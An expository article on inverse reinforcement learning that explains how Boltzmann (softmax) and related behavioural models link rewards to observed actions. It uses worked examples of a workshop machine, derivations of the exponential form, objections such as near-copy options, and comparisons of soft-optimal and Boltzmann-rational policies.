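# Boltzmann and Gaussian policy models in inverse reinforcement learning

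## What does it take to infer a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's objective from its actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a number for each thing the agent might do, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with recorded behaviour and infers the reward. It is closely related to revealed preference in economics, the practice of inferring what people value from what they choose. Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that work on eliciting preferences usually deals with single choices, while IRL deals with long sequences of choices in which each one affects what comes next.

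*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives three examples of people who want to infer a reward from behaviour: a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health economist studying how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots. None of them can observe the reward, but each has a log of situations, actions and what happened next. The agent who produced the log is called the *demonstrator*.

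A record of behaviour does not determine a reward by itself. The analyst also has to assume how the demonstrator's reward leads to actions. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions but does not always choose the best one. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a common choice is the Gaussian model, in which the action follows a normal distribution around a mean that depends on the situation. Both models greatly simplify how a demonstrator makes decisions.

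### Markov decision processes

The standard description of a task in this field is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities T(s' | s, a) give the chance of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor gamma, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by gamma^t. A *policy* pi(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

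For example, a workshop might have one machine, which is either working or broken on any given day. When it works, the operator can run it gently, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves it working, or run it hard, which earns 2 but breaks it half the time. When it is broken, the operator must spend the day repairing it, for a reward of −2, and it works again the next day. The discount factor gamma is 0.9.

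Two quantities tell the operator what to do. The value V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma × Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s'), summing over next states s'

Under the policy "always gentle", a working machine has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a broken one has value −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. Running the machine hard for one day and gently from then on has value 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 7) = 9.65. This is less than 10, and a policy is optimal if no single departure from it gives a higher value, so gentle running is optimal. A star marks the values of an optimal policy, so Q*(working, gentle) = 10 and Q*(working, hard) = 9.65. The optimal policy also depends on the discount factor. With gamma at 0.5, always running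 gently is worth 2 and running hard for the first day is worth 2.25, so the operator should run the machine hard.

### Inference from a perfect demonstrator

Control theorists studied how to infer a reward from behaviour decades before the question reached machine learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem, looked for the criterion functions that lead to that policy, and found methods of solution in some simple cases. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked whether every feedback rule that stabilises a linear system is optimal for some sensible quadratic cost. According to the short history in *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), he found that some are not, and characterised exactly which rules are. Russell (1998) brought the question to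 machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first well-known algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

Suppose the operator runs the machine gently every day, and an observer knows everything about the workshop except the cost of a repair, c. The observer assumes that the operator is perfectly optimal. A broken machine then has value 9 − c, so running the machine hard for one day is worth 10.55 − 0.45c, and running it gently is best whenever c is more than about 1.22. Repair costs of 2, 20 and 2 million all produce the same log, so the observer can infer only that c is above about 1.22, however long the log is.

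The problem is harder when the whole reward function is unknown, rather than just one number. A constant reward then fits any behaviour, because every action is optimal under it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a less trivial example, which assigns a fixed positive reward to the action the demonstrator chose in each state and zero to every other action. The observed policy is optimal under this reward by construction, but the reward only restates the behaviour.

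Ng and Russell named this problem *degeneracy*, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. Their heuristic was to choose, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A linear program can find this reward efficiently. This gives a single answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the analyst, not the data. In the workshop, with the other rewards held fixed, it would push the estimated repair cost up to whatever limit the analyst had set.

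Assuming perfect optimality can also lead the observer to misread occasional lapses. Suppose the operator runs the machine hard on one day in a hundred. A perfectly optimal agent never takes an inferior action, so the observer must conclude that the two actions are equally valuable and that the repair cost c is exactly 11/9. A more natural interpretation is that the operator strongly prefers gentle running but occasionally lapses. The problem arises because, as Cao and colleagues point out, an optimal agent typically uses one action per state, and its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. Here, the optimal behaviour changes only once, from "always hard" to "always gentle" as c passes 11/9, so it shows only which side of 11/9 the cost is on.

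### Behavioural models

The assumption that connects reward to behaviour is called the *behavioural model*. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) formally defines it as a function f that takes a reward function and returns a policy. If the demonstrator's true reward is r*, the observer sees the policy f(r*). To infer a reward, a reasonable algorithm should invert f, settling on some reward r' for which f(r') = f(r*).

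The behavioural model f must include the transition probabilities and the discount factor, since the same rewards led to gentle running at gamma = 0.9 and hard running at gamma = 0.5. Perfect optimality is also a behavioural model once it has a rule for breaking ties. If f maps several rewards to the same policy, no amount of data can separate them, so the reward is *identifiable* only up to differences that don't change the policy f produces.

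The policy itself is easy to estimate. Cao and colleagues divide the number of times the demonstrator took action a in state s by the number of visits to s. If the demonstrator keeps returning to every state, these fractions converge to the true probabilities. Recovering a reward from the probabilities is harder and depends entirely on f.

So what should f be? Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observes that strict optimality is often unrealistic for people, who make mistakes and have limited information and limited powers of thought. Most of the alternatives in use amount to noisy optimality, and their main ingredient is the *softmax* function. It turns a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ into probabilities:

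pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / lambda) / Σ exp(xⱼ / lambda), summing over all j

Here lambda is the *temperature*. Many authors instead multiply by beta = 1/lambda, the *rationality coefficient*. Every option gets some probability, and options with larger numbers get more. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, while lowering it towards zero makes the policy approach the perfect maximiser. Adding the same constant to every number changes nothing, because the constant cancels from the numerator and denominator. Other functions would also favour better actions, so choosing the exponential needs a separate argument, but the smallest possible example already shows that it is convenient for inference.

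### One state and two actions

Let there be a single state, in which the demonstrator chooses again and again between actions A and B. Either choice leads back to the same state, so the future is worth the same whichever action comes first, and the difference between Q(A) and Q(B) is just the difference between the two rewards. If the demonstrator applies softmax to the action values, dividing one probability by the other removes the denominator:

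P(A) / P(B) = exp((r(A) − r(B)) / lambda)

Taking logarithms runs the model backwards:

r(A) − r(B) = lambda × ln(P(A) / P(B))

In a Boltzmann model with temperature 1, a demonstrator who picks A over B 73% of the time has a reward gap between them of ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. At 50%, the gap is zero. At 100%, the formula divides by zero and the gap has no upper bound, so the behaviour shows only that A is better, as it would if we assumed a perfectly optimal demonstrator. We can infer the strength of the preference from how often the demonstrator mistakenly picks B, with more frequent mistakes implying a smaller gap.

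The same cases can be described by their *entropy*, the standard measure of how random a choice is. For probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. With two actions, it is highest at fifty-fifty, where it equals ln 2, and falls to zero when one action is certain. The table lists each case's entropy beside the gap inferred at temperature 1. The last column gives the typical error in the gap after 100 observed choices (the standard error, from the usual large-sample formula).

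| Share of A | Inferred gap r(A) − r(B) | Entropy | Typical error after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 100% | unbounded | 0 | none can be stated |

Strong preferences are therefore hard to measure even when the model is exactly right, although the choices still show which option the demonstrator prefers. If the demonstrator chooses A over B with probability 99%, a log of 100 choices will contain no B more than a third of the time, and the formula then gives an infinite difference in reward.

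However long the log is, the observer in this example cannot determine the overall level of reward or its scale. Payoffs of 1 and 0 produce the same choices as payoffs of 101 and 100, so the level is unknown. The scale is also unknown because the formula gives the gap in units of the temperature. A 73% share of A means a gap of about 1 if lambda is 1 and about 2 if lambda is 2, and the observer cannot tell which from the choices. Setting the temperature to 1 therefore assumes a scale.

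With more than one state, an observer can still infer gaps from the choice frequencies, but they are gaps in action values, which include future reward. If the operator in the workshop example chooses by applying softmax at temperature 1 to the optimal action values of 10 and 9.65, the machine runs gently on about 59% of working days. An observer can recover the gap of 0.35 from that figure and, if the repair cost c is the only unknown, solve 0.45c − 0.55 = 0.35 to get c = 2. An observer who assumed perfect optimality could conclude only that c was above 1.22.

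If the earnings from gentle and hard running are also unknown, many combinations of values could explain that single gap. Hard running might be unattractive because it earns little now or because it leads to high costs later. Cao and colleagues call separating immediate from future reward the fundamental challenge of IRL, and some of the ambiguity remains even with unlimited data.

### Copying a demonstrator and understanding one

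How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a machine to learn tasks such as driving, where it is difficult to specify how a driver trades off different goals. They assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features and used IRL to look for it. They proved that the learned policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. For this purpose, any reward that reproduces the behaviour is good enough, even if it misdescribes the driver's motives.

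Skalse is mainly concerned with the other purpose, finding out what a person wants, for which it is crucial that the inferred preferences match the real ones. The economist Robert Lucas raised a practical version of the same worry in 1976. He argued that people's decision rules shift when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict the new ones. Cao and colleagues apply this argument to IRL, where predicting what agents will do in a changed environment may require the specific rewards they face, not just any reward that fits their observed behaviour.

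Suppose the operator in the workshop is perfectly optimal and has always run the machine gently. The owner then fits a better bearing, so that hard running breaks the machine one day in ten instead of one day in two. If a repair costs 2, a hard day is now worth 10.73 against 10 for a gentle one, and the operator should switch. If a repair costs 20, a hard day is worth 9.11, and the operator should keep running the machine gently. Both costs fit the old log perfectly. A noisy operator's behaviour would have given more evidence about the repair cost. At temperature 1, before the new bearing, a repair cost of 2 leads to hard running on 41% of working days, and a cost of 20 leads to it on about two days in ten thousand.

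## Why should action probabilities grow exponentially with value?

The observer in the workshop saw the operator run the machine gently on 59% of working days and inferred a repair cost of 2. That inference relied on the exponential in the softmax function, and another rule could give a different cost for the same 59%. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have derived the exponential from several premises, which are easiest to compare for a single choice among actions with fixed values Q(a).

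### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. If a diner orders soup twice as often as salad when the menu has nothing else, then soup should remain twice as popular as salad after the restaurant adds steak, although the diner will order both less often. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). It implies that every option has a positive number v, its desirability, such that

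P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(b), summing over all available options b

IIA doesn't determine how v depends on reward. If all rewards are positive, v could equal the reward. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), a paper about how robots should model people, derives the softmax rule by separately assuming that v is exponential in reward.

A more basic premise can replace that assumption. If adding the same constant to every value makes no difference to behaviour, the odds between two actions can depend only on the gap between their values. Write these odds as ψ(d) for a gap of d. With three actions a, b and c, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so

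ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

If a gap of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, a gap of 2 must give 9 to 1 and a gap of 3 must give 27 to 1. The only increasing functions that behave like this are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(beta × d). Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, likewise derives the rule from IIA and invariance to shifts in utility, along with some further conditions. (*Logit* is the economists' name for softmax choice.)

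The argument needs the third action because, with only two, any increasing function of the gap in value is compatible with IIA (Pitis, 2026, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*). The operator's choice between gentle and hard running therefore gives no reason, by itself, to prefer the exponential.

### Noisy utilities

An older idea is that people always pick the option that seems best, but how good each option seems varies randomly. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled this variation as normally distributed noise. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden instead used the *Gumbel distribution*, a skewed bell curve in which the probability that the noise is below x is exp(−exp(−beta × x)).

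Suppose that each action's apparent value is Q(a) plus independent Gumbel noise. Action a wins with an apparent value of x if every other action comes out below x. Let S be the sum of exp(beta × Q(b)) over all actions. Multiplying the density for a by the probabilities for the others, and integrating over x, gives

P(a) = ∫ beta × exp(beta × Q(a)) × exp(−beta × x) × exp(−S × exp(−beta × x)) dx = exp(beta × Q(a)) / S

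This is the softmax rule. The background paper for the economics Nobel Prize (2000), which McFadden shared, calls it "analytically convenient" and notes that beta is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. Thurstone's normal noise leads to a different rule, called *probit*. With more than a few options, computing its probabilities means evaluating multiple integrals, and researchers developed simulation methods to cope. (Probit puts Gaussian noise on the values of actions, whereas in a Gaussian policy the action itself is normally distributed.)

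For two options, the Boltzmann and Gaussian models differ mainly in how they treat rare mistakes. The table gives the value gap an observer would infer under each model. The noise is scaled so that, in both models, the better option is chosen 73.1% of the time when the gap is 1.

| Share of the better option | Inferred gap, Gumbel noise (logit) | Inferred gap, normal noise (probit) |
|---|---|---|
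| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

An observer would need a great many choices to tell the two apart, and the disagreement is largest where the data are thinnest.

The Gumbel distribution is also the only noise distribution that produces logit probabilities. According to *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), McFadden proved that logit probabilities imply extreme-value noise, a family that includes the Gumbel distribution. Pitis cites a related 1977 result by John Yellott that, with three or more options and independent, identically distributed noise, choices satisfy IIA if and only if the noise is Gumbel, so Luce's axiom and McFadden's noise assumption are equivalent in that setting.

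Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, write that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological justification for why the noise in a person's head would follow a Gumbel distribution. Pitis mentions the possible explanation that someone who repeatedly takes the maximum of noisy estimates may end up with approximately Gumbel errors. Making this explanation exact for a sequence of decisions would require a justified model of the original noise and of how it spreads from one decision to the next.

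### Entropy and the cost of information

The softmax rule also follows from an optimisation problem with no noise in it. Suppose the agent chooses the probabilities p(a) directly, to maximise expected value plus lambda times entropy:

Σ p(a) Q(a) − lambda × Σ p(a) ln p(a)

The probabilities must sum to one, so we add a Lagrange multiplier η for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

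Q(a) − lambda × ln p(a) − lambda − η = 0

Only Q(a) and ln p(a) vary between actions, so p(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a) / lambda). The objective is strictly concave, so this is the unique maximum. Substituting this solution into the objective gives the highest total, lambda × ln Σ exp(Q(a) / lambda), known as the *soft value*.

With the workshop's values fixed at 10 and 9.65 and a temperature of 1, running the machine gently 59% of the time earns 9.86 on average and has an entropy of 0.68. Their sum is 10.53, more than the 10 from always running it gently.

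The exponential appears here because entropy contains a logarithm, so the derivation justifies the exponential only if there is a reason to use entropy. Other bonuses for randomness lead to other rules. For example, *sparsemax*, which Pitis discusses, gives sufficiently poor actions a probability of exactly zero.

One answer comes from statistics. Suppose an analyst knows only the demonstrator's average reward and wants a distribution that assumes as little else as possible. Maximising entropy for that average reward leads to the same equations, and so to the softmax rule. Matějka and McKay trace this link to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who used it in 1957 to reinterpret statistical mechanics, where the same exponential is called the Boltzmann distribution. On this reading, the entropy describes the analyst's ignorance, so the demonstrator need not value randomness.

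Kang proves that the entropy and Gumbel accounts produce identical behaviour once their scales match, even over long sequences of decisions. An observer therefore cannot tell from a log which is right, although they mean different things. In McFadden's model, the noise can represent real differences in taste, so a person who picks B 27% of the time may prefer B on those occasions. IRL researchers usually interpret those choices as mistakes.

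Another family of derivations starts from the fact that deciding well takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model an agent that trades expected utility against the cost of processing information. As *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains, the cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / p₀(a)), which measures how far the agent's choice probabilities p move from its starting probabilities p₀. The optimal probabilities are then

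p(a) ∝ p₀(a) × exp(Q(a) / lambda)

If the agent starts with equal probabilities, this is the ordinary softmax rule. If it doesn't, the observer can mistake a habit for a preference. Suppose a shopper values two brands equally but starts out nine times more likely to pick the first. An observer who assumes ordinary softmax at temperature 1 will infer a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, although the true gap is zero.

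In Matějka and McKay's more detailed account, the decision-maker doesn't know the payoffs and must give up some payoff to learn about them. A hiring firm, for instance, decides how long to interview candidates and what to ask. Learning reduces the decision-maker's net payoff by lambda times the expected reduction in the entropy of their beliefs. Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy chooses option i with probability proportional to exp((vᵢ + αᵢ) / lambda), where vᵢ is the true payoff. The weight αᵢ reflects how promising the option looked beforehand and does not depend on its true payoff. When all the options look alike in advance, the weights are equal and the ordinary logit rule follows. The temperature lambda is then the payoff lost per unit of entropy reduction, and the decision-maker makes mistakes because learning more was not worth that loss.

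### Deriving the entropy bonus from axioms

An entropy bonus conflicts with standard expected-utility theory, which values a lottery at the average of its prizes. The operator's mixture of gentle and hard running is worth 9.86 by that standard, yet its soft value of 10.53 is higher than that of either action. Pitis resolves the conflict by separating *chance*, meaning randomness in the environment, from *choice*, meaning the agent's own selection of an action. The rules for lotteries then apply only to chance. A *base prospect*, in Pitis's terms, is a starting state together with a deterministic plan, so that all the randomness comes from the environment. There are four axioms:

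1. The agent's preferences over lotteries among base prospects satisfy the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility.
2. The agent prefers "take action a, then follow plan X" to "take action a, then follow plan Y" exactly when X has the higher expected value from the states that a leads to.
3. The odds between two actions depend only on the gap in their values. In addition, the probability of an action depends only on how much the value of the whole menu would fall without it.
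4. Better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

Pitis also assumes that the usual relation between present and future value still holds when the agent will choose randomly later on. With at least three actions and a discount factor below 1, the theorem states that the agent's choices and values satisfy the third and fourth axioms if and only if, for some beta above zero, the agent applies softmax with rationality coefficient beta to the action values and values each state at its soft value:

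V(s) = (1/beta) × ln Σ exp(beta × Q(s, b)), summing over actions b

Using this V as the next state's value in the usual equation for Q(s, a) gives the *soft Bellman equation*. In each state, the softmax policy maximises expected value plus 1/beta times its entropy, so the entropy bonus follows from the theorem and doesn't have to be assumed.

The theorem relies heavily on the second half of the third axiom. At temperature 1, removing one of two equally good actions, each with probability ½, lowers the soft value by ln 2. Removing one of three, each with probability ⅓, lowers it by ln(3/2). In general, an action's probability must equal 1 − exp(−beta × the fall in soft value when it is removed). Pitis calls this a strong assumption, and there seems to be little reason to accept it unless one already finds the entropy bonus plausible. The theorem also assumes that being able to choose is valuable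 in itself, and it does not determine beta.

### Which derivations describe people?

Pitis presents the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe human choice. The statistical argument for entropy does not describe how people think. McFadden's model does, in that it assumes people's tastes vary in ways the analyst cannot see, but the Gumbel distribution is appealing largely because it gives a simple formula. Rational inattention gives the most complete psychological explanation, but it predicts ordinary softmax only when the options look alike before the person examines them.

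Pitis regards the agreement between so many derivations as evidence that the softmax form is structurally important. This agreement is weaker evidence about how people behave. Yellott's theorem shows that two of the routes are equivalent, and all of them, except the versions with unequal starting probabilities or beliefs, lead to a rule that satisfies IIA. If people violate IIA, the ordinary softmax rule is wrong about their behavior, regardless of how many derivations it has.

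There is good evidence that human choice is random, but much less that it takes the Boltzmann form. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects chose differently when they faced the same set of options again. It also reports that experiments have found systematic violations of Luce's rule, which the Boltzmann model satisfies.

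An analyst cannot test IIA with a typical log of demonstrations, because the demonstrator has the same actions available on every visit to a state. Any set of positive probabilities fits the softmax rule perfectly if the analyst is free to set Q(a) = lambda × ln p(a). Testing the axiom requires choices from different menus, or extra assumptions about the values. In 1984 Jerry Hausman and McFadden devised a test that estimates the model from the full set of options and again from a subset. If IIA holds, the two estimates should not differ systematically. Real data rarely cover every possible menu, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) works out what Luce's rule implies for whichever menus the data include.

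### Near-copies

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the best-known objection to IIA in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose a traveller finds the car and the bus equally good and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus that differs only in its colour. Under IIA, the odds between the car and the first bus remain even. The odds between the two buses are also even, so each option gets a third. The car's share therefore drops from 50% to 33%. With ten buses that differ only in colour, it would drop to 9%.

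A real traveller who doesn't care about colour would presumably still take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. An observer who assumes softmax at temperature 1 would then infer that the car is better than either bus by ln 2, or about 0.69, even though all three are equally good.

In the random-utility model, the trouble comes from assuming independent noise. A traveller who is tired of buses today is tired of both colours. *Nested logit* allows for this by putting similar options into groups whose noise is correlated. For the bus example, Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, gives the car's share as

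P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^k)

where k is the rationality coefficient for choosing between groups divided by the one for choosing within the bus group. At k = 1, this is ordinary softmax and the car gets a third. As k approaches zero, its share approaches a half, and at k = ½ it is 41%. Probit with correlated noise can also handle near-copies, at the cost of harder computation.

Gul and colleagues propose a different remedy, the *attribute rule*. The chooser first picks an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", then picks an option that has it. If the bus attribute has weight 3 and the train attribute has weight 2, a traveller facing one bus and one train takes the bus 60% of the time. With three buses, each bus gets 20% and the train still gets 40%. Luce's rule with the same weights would cut the train's share to 18%.

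Both remedies require knowing which options are duplicates, and Gul and colleagues argue that this depends on the chooser. A red bus and a yellow bus are not duplicates to a traveller who cares a great deal about colour. Matějka and McKay's decision-maker also ignores duplicates, if it knows in advance that they have the same payoff.

### Similar trajectories

In robotics, the options are often whole trajectories, such as the path of an arm carrying a cup. Every trajectory has a continuum of near-copies, since shifting it by a millimetre gives another that is almost identical. Bobu and colleagues point out that some trajectories have more near-copies than others. A path that squeezes between two obstacles has few, while a path through open space has many. A Boltzmann model over trajectories gives more total probability to paths through open space simply because there are more of them.

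This distorts inference as well as prediction. If a person demonstrates a path in a crowded part of the space, the model compares it with many similar paths that earn almost as much reward, so the robot learns too little from the demonstration. It learns too much from a path with few neighbours.

Bobu and colleagues' alternative, called LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

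p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ') dξ'

Here ξ is a trajectory, R(ξ) is its total reward and the temperature is 1. The similarity s(ξ, ξ') is highest when ξ and ξ' have the same features, such as their distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. If three paths are effectively identical and unlike all the others, each gets a third of the weight it would have had without the other two.

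They tested this on people recruited online, who chose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The control group had two equally long routes, one on each side of the obstacle, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people had two extra routes on the right, similar to the original one. Based on the control result, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact 41% did, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. With so few people, the observed share has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the result is evidence against the Boltzmann model but doesn't show that LESS is exactly right. Neither model predicted a tendency to favour one of the three right-hand routes.

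In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, reward inference was better when the observer assumed the model that had produced the data. LESS would therefore help a robot only to the extent that people behave more like LESS than like the Boltzmann model.

The last experiment used a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided it by hand as it carried a coffee mug, keeping it close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their bodies. Nobody can compute the sum over all trajectories for such an arm, so programmers approximate it with a random sample. Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with ten different samples of each size and measured how much the answers varied. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers from a single demonstration with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the advantage disappeared at 300 and 1,000. The table task showed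 a similar trend. In the body task, the two methods differed significantly only at 1,000.

When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the result reversed and Boltzmann was more consistent. They suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated the Boltzmann inference regardless of the sample. They could measure only consistency, not accuracy, because they did not know the participants' true rewards. The experiment therefore shows that Boltzmann inference can depend heavily on an arbitrary sample of alternatives, but not that LESS recovers what people want more accurately.

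The near-copy objection to softmax doesn't apply when the actions are truly distinct. Pitis defends IIA in such cases and adds that it lets a designer add or remove actions without recalibrating the preferences between the rest. Running a machine gently and running it hard are plausibly distinct actions, but steering angles are not. Pitis notes that extending the axioms to continuous actions would require the analyst to choose a reference measure, which sets how much weight each range of actions gets before reward is considered. If the analyst instead divides the angles into separate actions, with ten in the left half of the range and five in the right, a softmax driver who is indifferent between all of them will turn left two-thirds of the time.

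## How do the Boltzmann models in use differ from one another?

Softmax fully specifies how a demonstrator makes a single choice, but in a sequence of choices the value of an action depends on what the demonstrator will do next, so an analyst must also decide how to model later choices. The analyst can assume they are perfect, assume they are noisy too, or apply the exponential to whole trajectories instead of actions. IRL researchers have done all three, often under the same names ("Boltzmann", "maximum entropy"), and the resulting models can give different predictions of which action a demonstrator will usually take.

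### The Boltzmann-rational policy

The simplest model applies softmax to the ordinary optimal action values:

pi(a | s) ∝ exp(beta × Q*(s, a))

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses this rule to calculate how probable an expert's actions are under each candidate reward. It assumes that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. Beta represents the observer's confidence that the expert can pick good actions. The paper justifies the exponential only on the grounds that better actions should be more likely and that the form is "easy to reason with".

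Q* assumes perfect behaviour after the current action, so a Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it will make no more mistakes, even though it makes them at every step. For example, the workshop operator runs the machine hard on 41% of working days but still values a hard day at 9.65, which is calculated as if the operator will run the machine gently on every later day.

### The soft-optimal policy

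A soft-optimal agent takes its own future randomness into account. It maximises the expected value of

Σ gamma^t × (r(s_t, a_t) + lambda × H(pi(· | s_t))), summing over time steps t

where H is the entropy of its action probabilities in the current state. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived this policy, and Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed the principle at thesis length.

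The policy follows from the one-step derivation of softmax, with the future included in each action's value. Three equations define it:

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma × Σ T(s' | s, a) V_soft(s')

V_soft(s) = lambda × ln Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a) / lambda)

pi(a | s) = exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)) / lambda)

The first two equations are the soft Bellman equations, which Pitis derived from axioms. If the task has a last decision, the calculation starts there, where Q_soft is the immediate reward. The second equation turns those rewards into a soft value for each final state, the first uses these values to compute Q_soft one step earlier, and the two alternate back to the beginning. If the task never ends, one can start from any guess for V_soft and apply the two equations repeatedly. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this converges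 to a unique answer whenever gamma is below 1. Replacing the log-sum with a maximum gives the ordinary algorithm for finding an optimal policy.

In the workshop at temperature 1, the soft value of a working machine is 14.54. This includes the entropy of every day to come, whereas the earlier one-step figure of 10.53 included only a single day's. The soft action value is 14.09 for gentle running and 13.53 for hard running, so the soft-optimal operator runs the machine gently on 64% of days when the machine works, compared with 59% for a Boltzmann-rational operator. The soft-optimal operator is more careful because a broken machine can only be repaired, and a day with one possible action adds no entropy.

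An observer therefore infers different repair costs under the two models. If the log records gentle running on 59% of working days, the inferred cost is 2 under a Boltzmann-rational model and about 1.47 under a soft-optimal model at the same temperature. The soft-optimal estimate is lower because, in that model, part of the operator's caution comes from avoiding the loss of a day on which they could choose how to run.

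### Four mediocre options against one good one

The gap between the two models can be much larger. Suppose the temperature is 1 and there is no discounting. Action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Action B gives no reward but leads to a state with four actions, each of which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task.

The optimal action values are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so a Boltzmann-rational agent picks A with probability e / (e + e^0.5), or 62%. For a soft-optimal agent, the state after B has a soft value of

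ln(4 × e^0.5) = 0.5 + ln 4 = 1.89

which is more than the 1 that A is worth. This agent picks A only 29% of the time. It usually takes the action that earns half as much, because the four equal options add ln 4 to the value of B.

The bonus is proportional to the temperature. At any temperature below about 0.36, the soft-optimal agent prefers A. At temperature 1, confusing the two models reverses the inferred preference. If a soft-optimal demonstrator picks A 29% of the time and the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the observer concludes that each of the four actions has a reward of 1.89. If a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks A 62% of the time and the observer assumes soft optimality, the observer concludes that each has a reward of −0.89. The true reward is 0.5 in both cases, and more data would not correct the error.

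### Softmax over whole trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to complete trajectories. When each action has a known result, the probability of a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ) / lambda) / Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all feasible trajectories. In the four-option example there are five trajectories. The one through A has weight e, or 2.72, and each of the four through B has weight e^0.5, or 1.65. The trajectory through A therefore has probability 2.72 / 9.31, which is again 29%.

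This agreement with the soft-optimal policy holds for any task with deterministic transitions and no discounting. In such a task, the log-probability of each soft-optimal action is

ln pi(a_t | s_t) = (r(s_t, a_t) + V_soft(s_{t+1}) − V_soft(s_t)) / lambda

Adding these up along a trajectory cancels every soft value except that of the starting state. The sum is (R(τ) − V_soft(s_0)) / lambda, which is the trajectory formula with Z = exp(V_soft(s_0) / lambda). *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the same equivalence for undiscounted tasks of finite length.

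With discounting, the soft values no longer cancel. Gleave and Toyer restore the formula by raising the probability of each later action to the power gamma^t, but the results no longer sum to one. If gamma is 0.5 in the four-option example, the soft-optimal agent picks A 51% of the time, while softmax over discounted trajectory rewards gives A a probability of 35%. The two differ because the soft-optimal agent discounts the value of having a later choice along with later rewards, while the trajectory model counts all four later paths in full.

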